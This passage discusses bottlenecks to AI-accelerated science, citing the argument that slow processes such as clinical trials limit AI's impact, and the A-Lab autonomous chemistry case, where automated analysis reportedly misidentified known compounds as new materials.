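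Adding robots to a laboratory will not speed up some processes. Transformer notes that both sides of the data dispute mostly accept this, and that an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, cites Narayanan and Kapoor's example of AI speeding up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They suggest redesigning the trials instead of treating their length as fixed.

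Cheap trials can also reveal a fault in the verifier. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Software identified each product from its X-ray scattering pattern. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials. They argued that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted, and that the automatic analysis was not yet reliable enough to tell the difference. If they are right, running the robots faster would only have produced more mistaken discoveries, and the money would have been better spent on improving the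 analysis.
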